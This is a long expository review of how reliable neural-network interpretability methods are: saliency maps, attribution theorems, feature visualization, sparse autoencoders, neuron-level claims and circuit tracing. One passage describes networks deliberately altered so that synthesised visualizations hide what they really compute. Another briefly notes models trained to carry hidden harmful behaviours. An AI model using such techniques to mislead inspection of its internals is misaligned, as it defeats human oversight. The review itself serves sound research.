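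Guided Backpropagation multiplies the active filters by positive numbers only and adds them up, which reproduces each patch and therefore the whole photograph. The gradient adds up the same filters multiplied by both positive and negative numbers, so they cancel out and leave noise. Roughly a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for a close copy. The patches need to be small. When Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to every pixel instead, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

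Deconvolution ignores which units were active, so in this simple network it produces only noise. If the network has max pooling, deconvolution also recovers the image, because the recorded positions of the largest activations supply the missing information.

Training makes the copy incomplete. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so the picture leaves out plain areas and looks like a clean drawing of the object. It leaves out the same areas whichever class the researcher asks about. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 photographs. When they switched to another class, the gradient map changed a great deal, but the other two hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as "busby", a military fur hat. Again the gradient map changed and the other two stayed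 almost the same.

These results show that deconvolution can produce a sharp, recognisable fragment from random weights, so such a fragment is weak evidence of what a unit detects. They don't prove that the published fragments were wrong, because the results are about class scores, while Zeiler and Fergus had used deconvolution to study single units.

### Faults in the test

A heat map may also stay the same without being wrong. If a picture contains only a digit, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both correctly mark the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which training should change which part of the picture matters.

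In one task they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The network had to name the object that belonged to the first of two groups, here the espresso, and it learned to do this with about 77% accuracy. With both Guided Backpropagation and the gradient, the untrained network's map marked both photographs, but the trained network's marked only the espresso. This result seems compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation, because training can change which patches the early layers let through.

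So Guided Backpropagation does reflect training on some tasks. That doesn't make it reliable for ordinary photographs, and Yona and Greenfeld compared their maps by eye. They accept that a heat map must depend on the network, but conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found that noise can pass the test. A method that drew a new random picture every time would get an excellent score, because two random pictures have nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well. Several of the researchers had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on the test, so they had a stake in the question, but the argument about noise holds regardless.

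They also pointed out that scrambling from the top leaves the early layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. If one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group the same size, the weaker group will contribute more in at most about 3% of cases when the weights are random. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of such a network, the scores for its 1,000 classes stayed much the same, so it was correct for the heat map to stay the same too.

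They also tested the methods by replacing the 30 regions that a map marked as most important with blurred patches, one after another, and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation did considerably better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test. This test has its own problems, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. Guided Backpropagation might also do well only because it draws the main object, which is usually what the network relies on.

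Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling test only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Some researchers now use it this way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new kind of heat map, uses the test as one of several diagnostics.

Recent work also shows how much the verdict depends on the way researchers compare two maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network that produces its own heat maps. After researchers scrambled every weight, the new map still scored 0.963 for similarity to the old one on a common measure, where 1 means identical in pattern. But the most important tenth of the patches in each map overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The similarity score was high because both maps were smooth and had no negative values. A sign of this had appeared in 2018, when Grad-CAM passed the original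 test even though, on one of the measures, its maps changed as little as those of the two methods that failed.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar split for LIME and KernelSHAP. These methods divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels, hide different combinations of patches and estimate how much each patch matters. On two networks, the ranking of the pixels changed a lot after scrambling, but the outlines in the maps kept a similarity of about 0.86. The outlines come from the photograph because the program uses it to define the patches.

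### What a list of scores cannot settle

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which KernelSHAP estimates, are popular partly because they follow rules that sound reasonable. Both compare the input x with a *baseline* x̄, such as a blank image. Integrated Gradients gives input j the score

IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. SHAP instead averages the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

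*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, when a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

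Suppose someone uses Integrated Gradients to find out whether x1 matters to the counting network at (1, 1). The gradient is +1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) and −1 for the second, so it averages to zero and both inputs get a score of 0. A network that always outputs 0 would get the same scores. But switching x1 off changes only the counting network's output, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user's rule for interpreting the scores gives the answer "x1 matters" with probability q when both scores are 0. The rule is then right about the counting network with probability q and right about the other network with probability 1 − q. Its average accuracy over the two networks is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

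Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for every complete and linear method and for any two kinds of behaviour near an input, under two assumptions. First, the input can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that interests the user. Second, the family of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with suitable straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

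The theorem therefore rules out two common inferences: that an input with a score of zero has no effect, and that raising an input with a positive score raises the output. The first fails in the example. The second fails for the counting network at (0.6, 0.6), where Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 0.4, although raising either one lowers the output.

This is a worst-case result, because the user's rule has to work for every model in the family, and training may rarely produce the models on which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with experiments on eight standard datasets, in which complete and linear methods also failed to show how trained models would behave. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and remains reliable for very small changes. In their survey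 *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues make.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. One can test whether x1 matters at (1, 1) by changing x1 and seeing whether the output changes. Removing or altering a watermark in many X-rays can likewise show whether a network uses it, but only if someone has thought to check for the watermark.

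Later papers find other limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for each input can fail even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. XOR is a natural example because each input's effect depends on the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs are closely correlated. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other.

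### Where heat maps still help

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. They argue that each method addresses a slightly different question and that researchers should report choices such as the baseline along with the map. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) complain that there is no agreement on what heat maps are for. A map that explains why a network classified an image as a husky may highlight features that all dogs share, which doesn't help someone who wants to know why the image wasn't classified as a shih-tzu.

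The safest use of a heat map is to suggest an experiment. Lapuschkin and colleagues used their watermark map this way, and if the map had been wrong, the experiment would have shown it. But this use depends on the viewer noticing something odd. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and others planted misleading cues in images and trained networks to rely on them. Heat maps were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some maps also marked cues that the network didn't use. A heat map that shows nothing odd is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't rely on a misleading cue.

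People may not rely on the maps even when they have them. In 2020 Adebayo and others showed 54 participants image classifiers' answers along with heat maps, and asked them to judge whether the classifiers were fit for sale. Participants relied mostly on the answers and failed to identify defective classifiers from the maps.

Heat maps can also show which part of an image is enough to produce a result. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small region that keeps the network's output almost the same when blurred or distorted material replaces the rest of the image. This avoids a weakness of gradients, which can be large for a pixel even when its information is also available elsewhere in the image. The method tests candidate regions on the network during the search, but the region it finds may depend on the replacement material. Trędowicz and colleagues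 found that networks of different designs often rely on different regions of the same photograph.

In medicine, a map that points a doctor to the right part of a scan can be useful even if it explains little about the network. The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes mixed results. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and similar methods often failed tests of reproducibility and of sensitivity to the network's weights. For collapsed lungs, maps based on a vision transformer's attention marked the abnormal area better than Grad-CAM did, and doctors rated them more highly. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks don't consistently produce maps that mark the right place more accurately.

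### Do synthesised images show how a unit normally works?

Synthesised images raise a different problem, because the network never receives anything like them in ordinary use. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues exploited this by adding a small circuit to an image classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial-looking images produced during synthesis. The units responded to photographs as before and the network kept its accuracy, but when the input looked artificial, the circuit controlled the response and made the synthesised pictures show whatever the researchers wanted. In 2024, Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues achieved a similar deception by training a network further, without adding any units.

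Few people have a reason to manipulate their own network this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks. They synthesised an image for a class and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. As a baseline, they compared photographs of different classes. Through much of the network, the synthesised image was no more similar to photographs of its own class than photographs of other classes were. The activations became similar only towards the end. A synthesised image can therefore produce the same answer as a photograph even though the network processes the two differently.

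Their theoretical results concern what we could learn from the image even if the search worked perfectly. The image would show the input at which a unit is most active, but we could infer very little from it about the unit's response to other inputs, as h1 and h2 in the counting network showed. Adding the input at which each is least active wouldn't help with those two units, because both are zero at (0, 0). Geirhos and colleagues prove that these extremes allow reliable predictions only for very restricted kinds of function, such as a straight line in one input, where the two ends determine everything in between. Neural networks in general are not restricted in this way.

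None of this shows that most synthesised images are wrong. It supports Olah and colleagues' advice to check them against real photographs.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit?

If pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict what activates it. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021 with units from GoogLeNet. Participants saw some images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were either synthetic or photographs.

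In the first experiment, which had ten participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who saw only one example of each kind scored 65% with synthesised images and 73% with photographs. Synthesised images therefore carry information about a unit, but less than photographs, which are a simple alternative and require no search. The task was easy, since one of the two new photographs activated the unit strongly and the other hardly at all. It may also have favoured photographs because the new images were photographs too.

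Later in 2021, Roland Zimmermann, Borowski and others tested one possible defence of synthesised images, which is that the search isolates what causes a unit to activate, while photographs show only what tends to appear when it is active. They asked people which of two patches in a photograph, when covered, would change the unit's activation more. People who had seen no example images were right 60% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had seen synthesised images and 66% to 67% for those who had seen photographs or other kinds of picture. The differences between kinds of picture were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

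In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine vision models. None of the models was easier to interpret by this standard than GoogLeNet, a 2014 model, and the most recent designs appeared to be harder.

Experiments with people are expensive and often apply to only one task, as Elisha and colleagues note. In 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues therefore developed an automatic score that predicts how well people would do in such experiments, and applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

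## Does a finding about one unit, input or run hold more widely?

Someone who can predict which photographs will activate a unit may still not know whether the network relies on that unit, or whether another training run would produce a similar one. Likewise, a correct explanation of how the network handles one prompt may not apply to the next. Researchers have argued longest about units that respond to seemingly unrelated things, because even a large set of pictures may not be enough to describe one.

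### The cat-and-car unit

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, an essay about the units of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They could identify what many of the units detected, such as curves or dogs' heads. But one unit was polysemantic, responding to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its activation alone doesn't show whether a photograph contains a cat or a car. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that single units, although the most obvious parts of a network to study, are not natural ones for people to understand.

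The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network has to represent more things than it has units, so it represents each thing with a combination of units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts. If activations can be negative as well as positive, the two activations together give a point on a plane, and each concept can have its own direction from the centre, 72 degrees from the next. To read off a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adds the results.

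If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog", about 0.31 for the two neighbouring concepts and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes everything except "dog". If both of dog's neighbours are present but "dog" is not, the reading is 0.62 for "dog" and only 0.19 for each neighbour. After the bias and ReLU, only "dog" remains. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

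The hypothesis is discouraging for anyone who studies single units, because it implies that a unit could respond to an almost arbitrary mix of things, provided they seldom appear at the same time. Olah and colleagues thought they had seen this in InceptionV1, where a unit for cars in one layer fed a set of units in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores concepts in combinations of units, researchers need a way to find the combinations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Fel and colleagues used on DINOv2. It learns to copy a layer's activations x by way of a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero:

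f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the copy x̂, and the second penalises using many items from the list at once. Researchers call the items *features*. Each feature stands for one combination of units, given by a column of W_d, and people name it by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer of a language model with the best available copy usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Features can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing, since autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights have received interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for trained transformers. A feature with a convincing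 name is therefore weak evidence of learning, for much the same reason as a heat map that barely changes when the network is scrambled.

### Do the readable units matter?

Researchers who can name only some of a network's units tend to study those. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether they are also the units that the network needs most. They measured how far each unit in an image classifier favours one class:

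selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The score ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. When Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time, the loss of accuracy had little or no relation to selectivity, so removing an easily interpreted unit was not especially damaging to accuracy.

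The counting network for XOR has the same property. If the correct answers 0 and 1 are the classes, h1 has an average activation of 1 for both, so its selectivity is 0. h2 is active only when the answer is 0, so its selectivity is 1. But switching off h1, the unselective unit, does more damage than switching off h2.

Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does help predict the unit's effect on individual classes. An average over 1,000 classes can hide a large drop in accuracy on one of them. So someone who finds a unit for lamps may learn something useful about how the network recognises lamps, but very little about the rest of it.

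A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on the examples used to study it. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT. A unit could appear to represent one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any ordinary collection contains. In the counting network, a researcher whose examples never had both inputs on would conclude that h1 detects "exactly one input is on", which fits all of those examples but is wrong for (1, 1). Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing each interpretation on more than one dataset.

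### A new reading of the old example

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, has since rejected its account of the cat-and-car unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. He looked again at the images that activated the unit for one thing they might have in common, and proposed a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

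The unit's other responses support this. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, V-shaped flames activate it too, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The flames and pool tables are the strongest evidence, because a detector of cats and cars would be unlikely to respond to them.

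Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later qualified the claim in a revision of 30 October, which says that the unit does still detect cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share. This is a weaker claim than that the unit detects only Vs. If a cat activates the unit more than an equally sharp V in some other object does, the shape explains why the unit responds to both cats and cars but doesn't fully describe what it detects. One could test this with images of cats' faces altered to remove the V from their outlines.

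Cammarata also reinterprets the car feature that seemed to spread into dog units. Superposition requires later units to extract the features from the combination, and he says nothing in InceptionV1 does that here. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

He proposes *recursive generalization* instead of superposition, meaning that a developing unit comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case, in which a unit was active on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there as well.

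The "pr" unit is a convincing example of a mixture that only looked arbitrary. The "diy" unit is less clear. The steps in its development explain why its meanings share a unit, but a reader who sees that the unit is active still doesn't know whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

Cammarata's other evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. He now says that improving the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, makes 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. This seems to conflict with Zimmermann's finding that more accurate vision models tend to have units that are harder to interpret. However, Cammarata judged whether he could make sense of a unit, not whether people could predict its responses.

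### Percentages that do not compare

The essay became famous for contrasting two percentages. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the units in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 90% of the cases he examined in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, have one main function.

Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how the 2023 project used GPT-4 to analyse units in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 looked at passages that activated a unit and wrote an explanation. A language model then predicted the unit's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The recent audits instead check whether the things that activate a unit belong together.

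| Result | Model | What was examined | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 units | An explanation that predicted activations well enough, by the most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 units | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles of units, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

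The same unit can fail the first test and pass the others. Cammarata describes a unit for the Titanic that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An explanation limited to the Titanic would predict those weak activations badly, but a person looking mainly at the strong ones would say the unit has one meaning.

The comparison is harder still because Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends, or poles, of a unit's activation separately. A unit in a model like Qwen3-32B multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A unit that responded to cats at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a unit are independent, only 81% of units have one main job at each pole, and those two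 jobs may be unrelated.

The 70% for GPT-2 XL is the better comparison because the model is the same. Sampling error matters little here, since chance would rarely move the result for 500 random units by more than about four percentage points. How strictly someone applies the phrase "one main meaning" matters more. Cammarata says his own estimates for Qwen3-32B depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. In that model, another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs by his estimate, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He offers the numbers as a rough guide, partly because early reviewers felt lost without any.

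Goodfire, where Cammarata works, also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because its business is interpretability. It lists a system it deployed with the Japanese company Rakuten and invites other organisations to become partners. IBTimes UK reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. This commercial interest is a good reason to want outside checks, although Cammarata is also contradicting papers that established his own reputation.

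### Objections and further tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". IBTimes UK reports that he found its definition of a single meaning too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubts that naming units would ever give a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a unit for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a unit for socks. The half-trained XOR network likewise went wrong because of a connection, not a hidden unit.

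Other researchers were harsher. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review the essay was little more than a hunch. In the same report, Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of the best models' internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. thezvi thinks the work is good but agrees that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

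Any collection of images will seem to have a theme if someone looks at it for long enough. To guard against this, a researcher can write down a description of the unit and use it to predict something new. Goodfire did this the following month in a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of units in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given these descriptions, a separate model could distinguish text that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

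These are real predictions, so they are better evidence than the audits. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "Colorado" will easily separate passages about Colorado from most random text, so a harder test would include passages about Utah. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a unit off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The researchers accept that some units are polysemantic.

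Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations can be ignored, since much of the argument for single meanings depends on this. Their model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

An outside check soon showed that this figure depends on the model and on which units are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many units 23 open models had to keep for each token. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that handles every token. If it is included, their model keeps about 18% of its active units under their rule, not 7.8%. Among models without experts, larger ones needed a smaller share of their units but more units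 in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 units per token. Someone interpreting the largest model would thus have to follow about 20 times as many units, even if each had a clear meaning. The post doesn't test the 90% claim, which needs people or models to label units.

The choice of text matters here, as it did for BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain and predict what models do in unexpected situations. But a description that holds on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that researchers want it to explain.

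Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support Cammarata's conclusion by looking at what a unit contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Each unit in a transformer's middle layers adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, so its contribution may be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

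### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Even a perfect list of what units mean would not show how they work together to produce an answer. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that draws the steps as an *attribution graph*, one prompt at a time. They build it as follows:

1. They train a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. Their version reads the input to one layer and can contribute to the results of that layer and all later ones.
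2. They run the model on a prompt and replace its units with the transcoder's features. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at the values from the original model. They also add whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output.
3. They draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature t that it affects. With the attention fixed, its strength is simply a_s·w_st, the activation of s multiplied by the weight between them.
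4. They remove the features and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and four-fifths of the explained behaviour.
5. They group similar features by hand, then change some of them in the original model to see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

A second paper from the same team traced how the model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt, which its correct answer alone would not have shown.

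Ameisen and colleagues describe serious limits to their method. Without the error terms, their best transcoder for a small model gave the same next token as the original model on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs treat attention patterns as given and don't explain them. Many graphs are too complicated to follow, and the team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The transcoder may also reach the same result as the original layer by a different route, so they test the graph on the original model.

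Another limit is that a graph contains only active features, although an inactive one may be essential. In the counting network, for example, the graph at (0, 1) would have an arrow of strength 1 from x2 to h1 and another from h1 to the output, but it would leave out h2, which is inactive. At (1, 1), both inputs feed both hidden units, whose contributions of +2 and −2 to the output cancel out. Both graphs are correct, but someone who had only the first would see an input raising the output through h1 and would not know that h2 exists, or that the output is 0 when h2 is active.

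Researchers have tried several ways to check whether a finding holds beyond one prompt. The simplest is to take a feature from that prompt's graph and see where else it is active. For sums such as 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues plotted features over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. One feature was active whenever one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. It was also active in texts with no written sum, such as one where the model had to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. So this part of the mechanism applies well beyond the prompt in which it was found.

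They also calculated prompt-independent weights between features. Many of the largest weights connect features that are rarely active together, so these weights have almost no effect. To filter them out, the researchers had to account for how often features are active together in a sample of text, so the result again depends on the choice of text.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own units are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so they trace circuits through those units instead of a transcoder's features. They look for units that matter across a whole task, and around a hundred were enough to control the model's behaviour when making verbs agree with their subjects. Using the model's own units avoids training a second model, which can be a considerable task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit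 Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, for example, used transcoders trained on 100 million tokens to repeat Anthropic's method on GPT-2 Small, which is very small by current standards.

### What changes with the seed

A second model trained to interpret the first has its own random start. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model with the same data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models, and it was worse for a popular recent design than for the original one with the λ penalty.

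The language model was identical each time, so these differences can't come from what it had learned. A feature that only one autoencoder finds may still be useful, and both autoencoders may reproduce the activations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a practical way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Transcoders are trained in a similar way, so a second one might well produce an attribution graph with different features for the same prompt. Tests on the original model would show whether both graphs were right about the effects.

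Changing the seed of the language model itself affects its units. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which Nanda co-wrote, compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through each model and looked for pairs of units in different models that were consistently active on the same tokens. Only 1–5% of the units had such counterparts, and those that did usually had clear meanings.

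Given this result, researchers who display a clear unit may have picked one that would recur in another run, so their example may be more general than critics suppose. But they can't infer that the other 95% or more of the units would recur too. Two models without matching units may still compute the same thing, because one may spread over several units what the other does with one. For instance, the three versions of NETtalk grouped sounds similarly despite their different weights.

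Sometimes the seed does change what a network learns to do. In a 2020 study, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, each from a different seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

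Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies fall into clusters. They took two trained classifiers with weights θ_A and θ_B and tested the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B, with t from 0 to 1

When a line joined two networks in the same cluster, the networks along it worked about as well as those at the ends. When it joined networks from different clusters, the loss rose in the middle. The clusters also differed in how their networks handled unfamiliar sentences. Networks in one cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in another relied on grammar.

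The two XOR networks have such a barrier between them. Both have an error of zero, but if we average their weights and biases, the outputs become 0, −0.25, 1 and 0.75 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The average squared error is then about 0.53, more than twice the 0.25 of a network that always outputs 0.5.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks work differently, however. If we swap the counting network's two hidden units, along with their connections, it computes the same thing in the same way. Yet averaging the original with the swapped version gives an error of about 1.69. This matters less for Juneja's classifiers, because they all started from the same pretrained BERT and so their units began in the same order. The separate tests on unfamiliar sentences also greatly strengthen the case that those classifiers work differently.

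Sharing a base model can also help findings about single units carry over from one model to another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared language models before and after further training that gave them hidden or harmful behaviours, and found that this training reused functions the units already had. Many of the labels given to a base model's units may therefore still apply to models trained further from it, though not to a model trained from a new random start.

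How much the seed matters also depends on the training data. In 2024 Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis trained language models on English sentences that could teach them either a rule about word order or the correct rule about grammatical structure. When the data had intermediate levels of diversity and complexity, models trained with different seeds behaved differently. Some runs were also unstable, so the rule a researcher found could depend on when training stopped.

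## What is missed by examining only the finished network

Even after a stable training run, the final weights may not show when the network acquired an ability or what that ability depended on. Researchers have tested how much this matters by examining earlier checkpoints and, in some cases, by changing the training.

### An ability that arrives suddenly

A language model can use the beginning of a text to predict the rest, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this as the average loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 500th. In models with two or more layers, the difference was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training in both small and large models. A difference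 of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

Induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text, formed in the same window of training. The researchers compared the models' predictions before and after this window on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The models had become better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They had become worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", as a model that had learned to copy would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

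The final checkpoint contains both the induction heads and the ability to learn from context, but it doesn't show that they appeared together during training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this shared timing is only a correlation. The models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would help them form induction heads and do much else. The researchers also had only 15 checkpoints for large models.

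They therefore changed the architecture to see whether the two would move together. An induction head normally needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer first has to copy information about each token to the token after it. In a transformer, each token has a *key*, a list of numbers that determines which later tokens will attend to it. The researchers mixed the key k of each token j with that of the token before it:

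k′_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they normally lack, and models with more layers developed it earlier.

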